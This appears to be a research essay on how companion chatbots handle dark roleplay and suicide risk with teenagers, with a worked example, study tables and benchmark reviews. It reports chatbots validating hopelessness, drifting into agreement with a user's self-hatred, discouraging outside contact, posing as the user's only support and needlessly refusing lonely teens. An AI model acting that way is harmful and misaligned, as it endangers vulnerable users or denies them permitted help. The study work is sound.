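In a better reply, the bag stays on the chair, since a sudden apology would misrepresent what happened. The narrator mentions that one friend won't look up from her food, and that a girl from Mara's art class is eating alone by the window. The chatbot asks whether Mara speaks, sits somewhere else or walks out. The user has Mara ask what she did wrong, and the friend with the bag shrugs. The chatbot then invites the user to write a few lines as the friend who won't look up. She writes that the friend is scared of being left out next.

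The girl now has a possible explanation besides "nobody could like me." The chatbot doesn't know what her real friends think, so it shouldn't tell her the new explanation is true or press her to forgive them.

Then the chatbot ends the scene. Mara eats by the window, the bell rings, and she goes home still hurt but with someone to sit with tomorrow. Outside the story, the chatbot asks the girl how she feels compared with when she started, and whether she would want to try anything Mara did. It doesn't offer another scene. If the girl asks for the same lunch scene the next night, the chatbot could start from the following morning instead. After several nights, it should mention the repetition and ask whether the story is still helping.

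### When the despair is real

A few nights later, the girl writes that Mara can't see the point of another week. Then she adds, outside the narration, that she knows how Mara feels.

The chatbot stops playing any character. It tells her that it is an AI, that it has paused the story and that it is asking about her, not Mara. It asks directly whether she is thinking about suicide. If she is in immediate danger, it urges her to call emergency services and go to an adult nearby.

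Suppose she says she has had such thoughts but feels safe tonight. The chatbot asks who she could tell. She says her mother would panic, so it asks what she is afraid her mother would do. It then helps her write a two-line message asking her mother to come and sit with her. If home were part of the problem, they would choose an aunt or a school counsellor. It gives her a helpline number in case nobody answers, and keeps talking to her until she has reached someone. It doesn't promise secrecy, and it doesn't return to Mara that night.

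If the teenager says she only meant the story, the chatbot can thank her and continue the story in a less bleak direction. It should ask again if she gives another hint that she is talking about herself.

This sequence follows the training that some schools and community groups give to ordinary people. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes programmes that teach people to raise the subject of suicide openly, persuade the person to get help and put them in touch with it.

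### The evidence for each behaviour

Most of these behaviours come from research on people, and the step from there to a chatbot is largely a guess.

| Behaviour | Finding behind it | Tested in a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mood | Counsellors measure symptoms at every session of prolonged exposure | Adults answered mood checks during roleplay, but nobody tested whether the checks helped |
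| Shifting viewpoint | Self-distancing, role reversal and listeners who reframed an upsetting film | Partly: people coped better later after an AI's adaptive replies than after reassurance, but they were not writing stories |
| Offering agency | Patients who rescript a painful memory change what happens in it | No |
| Limiting repetition | Brooding predicts later depression in adolescents | No |
| Closing the scene | Trauma therapies plan their endings, though no trial has tested the ending alone | No |
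| Debriefing | Patients in prolonged exposure discuss each recounting with the counsellor | No |
| Leaving the character | Suicide prevention training teaches people to ask directly | Only with simulated users, which can't show whether it helps |

The mood checks come from the roleplay platform that Deng and colleagues built, which showed participants emoji when they logged in and after each of two five-minute stretches of chat. Participants answered all 2,142 checks, but the researchers were paying them, and their answers didn't change what the characters did next. Frequent checks might even encourage rumination, which experimenters induce by asking people to think about their feelings.

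The same study offers modest support for writing a kind character into the scene, such as the girl by the window, who has a small part. Mentors and supportive friends raised users' mood in all four groups, from the healthiest to the most distressed, while the results for hostile and romantic characters varied much more.

Debriefing here means a short conversation after the story, not the single-session treatment that failed to prevent PTSD. Participants in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* suggested a "lobby" character, a neutral host who appears after an intense chat and asks how it went. One participant imagined the host then asking whether the teenager wanted to talk to someone else, which could easily keep a tired 15-year-old on the app for another hour. Bhat proposes prompting users to reflect and repeatedly asking whether they consent to where the story is going. Nobody has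 tested either proposal.

The interviewees also preferred what the researchers call soft stops, in which the story changes direction. In one example, a character remembers his honour and leaves the bedroom. The interviewees thought a blunt refusal might frustrate teenagers or send them elsewhere. That is plausible for a kissing scene, but a soft stop would be a mistake when a user hints at suicide, because she needs to know that the chatbot is asking about her, not her character.

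### Recognising distress inside a story

The girl made her distress easier to notice by stepping outside the narration. If only Mara had voiced despair, the chatbot would have had much less evidence that the girl herself was distressed. The recent tests with suicidal users show that noticing the danger isn't enough, but those users spoke as themselves, so the tests can't show how often current models would miss despair in a character's lines.

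In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model simulated six people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The chatbots were four general models, Replika and three Character.AI characters: a best friend, a therapist and a bully. A second model judged whether each chatbot recognised the risk and counted harmful behaviours, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or discouraging contact with other people.

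| Chatbot | Conversations in which it fully recognised the risk | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Replika and the Character.AI characters | 44% to 58% | 77% to 93% |

Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the danger about equally often, but Grok was about eight times as likely to reach five harmful behaviours. Across the general models, recognition correlated only weakly with harm (−0.165). When the simulated teenagers had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 4.2 for the general models.

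The exact counts may be inaccurate. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check the judging model's counts. That model, GPT-5.4, also came from the same company as one of the chatbots it judged. Neither problem is likely to explain the wide gap between Grok and Claude.

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models replied more safely when told that a user was expressing suicidal thoughts. Without being told, the models gave risky replies mainly because they overlooked the disclosure, and sometimes because they refused to engage. Telling them made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer, and may have made some riskier. A company that adds a detector for suicidal thoughts would therefore also need to ensure that the chatbot responds safely once alerted.

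The closest evidence on fiction comes from simulated therapy. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), a Character.AI persona built on a simulated patient's dark metaphors. It eventually stopped offering other perspectives and agreed with the patient's self-hatred. The researchers call this "unchecked co-rumination". The simulated patient then died by suicide, but a language model generated that outcome, so it doesn't show what a person would have done. The drift towards agreement is the worrying part, because it is easy for a chatbot to fall into when playing a role in a story.

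The opposite mistake is to treat every sad line as a disclosure of real distress. Blake and colleagues suspect that some research on chatbot harms has mistaken playful trolling for distress. A chatbot that asked about suicide whenever a character despaired would soon be tiresome to write with, and users would learn to dismiss the question. It makes more sense to ask about suicide when a user speaks outside the narration, when details match events they have described as real, or when someone who usually writes comedies starts writing bleak stories. These cues are reasonable guesses, but nobody has tested them.

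*RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a safety rule for a chatbot playing an undead king. The chatbot must stay in character during ordinary fictional conflict but de-escalate immediately if the player uses a safeword, asks to stop, says they are under 18 or shows real distress. Using the safeword against the player in the story counts as a clear breach. But the specification also rewards complete immersion, including answering questions about the game as if they were about the king's world. These requirements conflict when a player says something ambiguous, because the chatbot would have to break immersion to check on them. For minors, the safety rule should take priority.

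Measuring how well a chatbot recognizes suicide risk in fiction would not be hard. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), evaluators played fictional clients and wrote a message the client might type for each risk factor on a list. Researchers could have evaluators write each message twice, once as the client and once as a line for a character the client is playing, and compare how many the chatbot missed in each version.

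### Interruptions and helpline messages

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Leading models already do this almost every time. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, and the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them.

The scripted user then declined help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of those replies. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal but asked about safety every time. Of all replies urging the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. When asked this in the canteen example, the girl revealed her worry about her mother, and this led to a message she could send.

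Chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. Nobody knows how many times a chatbot should repeat the suggestion, so stopping sooner may not be worse. The scripted user was given no age and refused in the same words each time, whereas a real teenager might explain or change their mind.

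Evidence from real people is thinner and comes from adults. Nepal and colleagues note that when search engines show crisis line details to people searching about suicide, only a minority call. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would often or always use one. Because the survey included only people who had used AI in a crisis, it probably overstates general reluctance to call, but these are the people a chatbot's helpline message has to persuade.

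About a third of them had chosen a chatbot because they feared that other people would judge them, and a phone number does little to ease that fear. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot should prepare the user to take a positive step, such as contacting a friend, while reducing any immediate danger. Helping the user write the message to a parent fits this advice, though the study didn't test it.

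A chatbot's refusal may seem more harmful in the first hours than it proves to be over time. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals examples of chatbots refusing to engage. Participants rated the effect at 3.49 within hours and 4.07, or about neutral, over days or longer, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). They were predicting the effect on other people, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so ordinary refusals might score better.

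None of these studies measured whether real users left after a helpline message or called the number. A company could test how the wording affects whether users leave by varying it randomly, but staying in the chat is a poor measure of success when the aim is for the user to talk to someone else.

### Imitating therapy

A chatbot that checks moods, changes painful scenes and talks about the story afterwards will start to seem like a therapist. A teenager may then confide serious problems to it and tell nobody else, because they feel they are already getting help.

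A chatbot labelled a "therapist" is not necessarily competent. In Liao, Lim and colleagues' test, the Character.AI therapist reached five harmful behaviours in 92.5% of conversations, more often than the character designed as a bully. In the simulated therapy study, versions of ChatGPT and Gemini prepared for a particular counselling method assessed risk more often than the Character.AI persona did. But all of them handled a crisis in much the same way once they had identified it, so better preparation helped them notice a crisis but did not improve how they responded to it.

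A therapist also has duties that a chatbot can't take on by copying the techniques. A counsellor who hears about suicidal thoughts will check on the patient later that week, discuss the case with a supervisor and answer for a bad decision. A chatbot can't go and find a teenager who has closed the app.

The chatbot should do only what a sensible drama teacher might do with a sad scene. It can offer choices, suggest another character's view and bring the story to an end. It shouldn't call itself a therapist, explain the user's problems to them or guide them through a memory of abuse. Even in imagery rescripting, many patients needed a therapist's help to change a remembered scene of this kind. One expert in the interviews described the proper role of AI as "a little kick out the door before therapy". If a user starts to re-enact abuse, the chatbot should pause the story and help them tell a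 trusted adult, as it would if they expressed suicidal thoughts.

### Benchmarks for conduct with minors

Several benchmarks published in 2026, including Mock and colleagues' SAFE-Teen, measure how models treat young users. None tests how models handle a long, dark story with a distressed teenager, but each covers something such a test would need.

| Benchmark | Young people it concerns | What it adds |
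|---|---|---|
| SAFE-Teen | Aged 13 to 17 | 106 scenarios by clinicians, with 983 variations in how the teenager behaves |
| CAREBench | Minors in general | Risks that come before open harm, including emotional dependence |
| KIDBench | Aged 7 to 11 | A comparison of replies with and without the child's age |
| QH-Bench | Chinese adolescents | Separate scores for single replies and longer conversations |

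*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts, some written as if by a child and others as if by someone trying to exploit one. Failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%. The judges had to disregard any fictional frame. That rule is right for a request to script an adult's manipulation of a child, since the script would work just as well outside the story, but it would be wrong for the canteen scene, where the fiction lets the girl look at the event from another side.

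CAREBench also doesn't penalise needless refusals. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues expect developers to measure those separately. A developer who relied on CAREBench alone could improve a model's score by making it refuse more, even when a teenager only wants to write about feeling lonely at lunch.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) used KIDBench and found that hints of a child's age improved replies by 8.6% to 46.8%, and that stating the age improved them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. Telling the model that it is writing with a minor is therefore an easy precaution, though KIDBench did not cover teenagers. Replies also got worse over several turns, by up to 0.959 points on a 5-point scale, and dark roleplay can run for hundreds of turns.

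A chatbot can score well on average and still fail seriously in some replies. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) introduces a benchmark, QH-Bench, and tests 13 models on it. Even the leading models gave some replies that received negative scores. The researchers warn that no score on the benchmark shows that a model is suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised.

A benchmark for dark roleplay could use pairs of nearly identical stories. In one version, only the character Mara would be in despair, and in the other, the user would be too. A chatbot would lose points for breaking off the first story or continuing the second. The test should also have the user return to the same scene on later nights, to check whether the chatbot notices the repetition.
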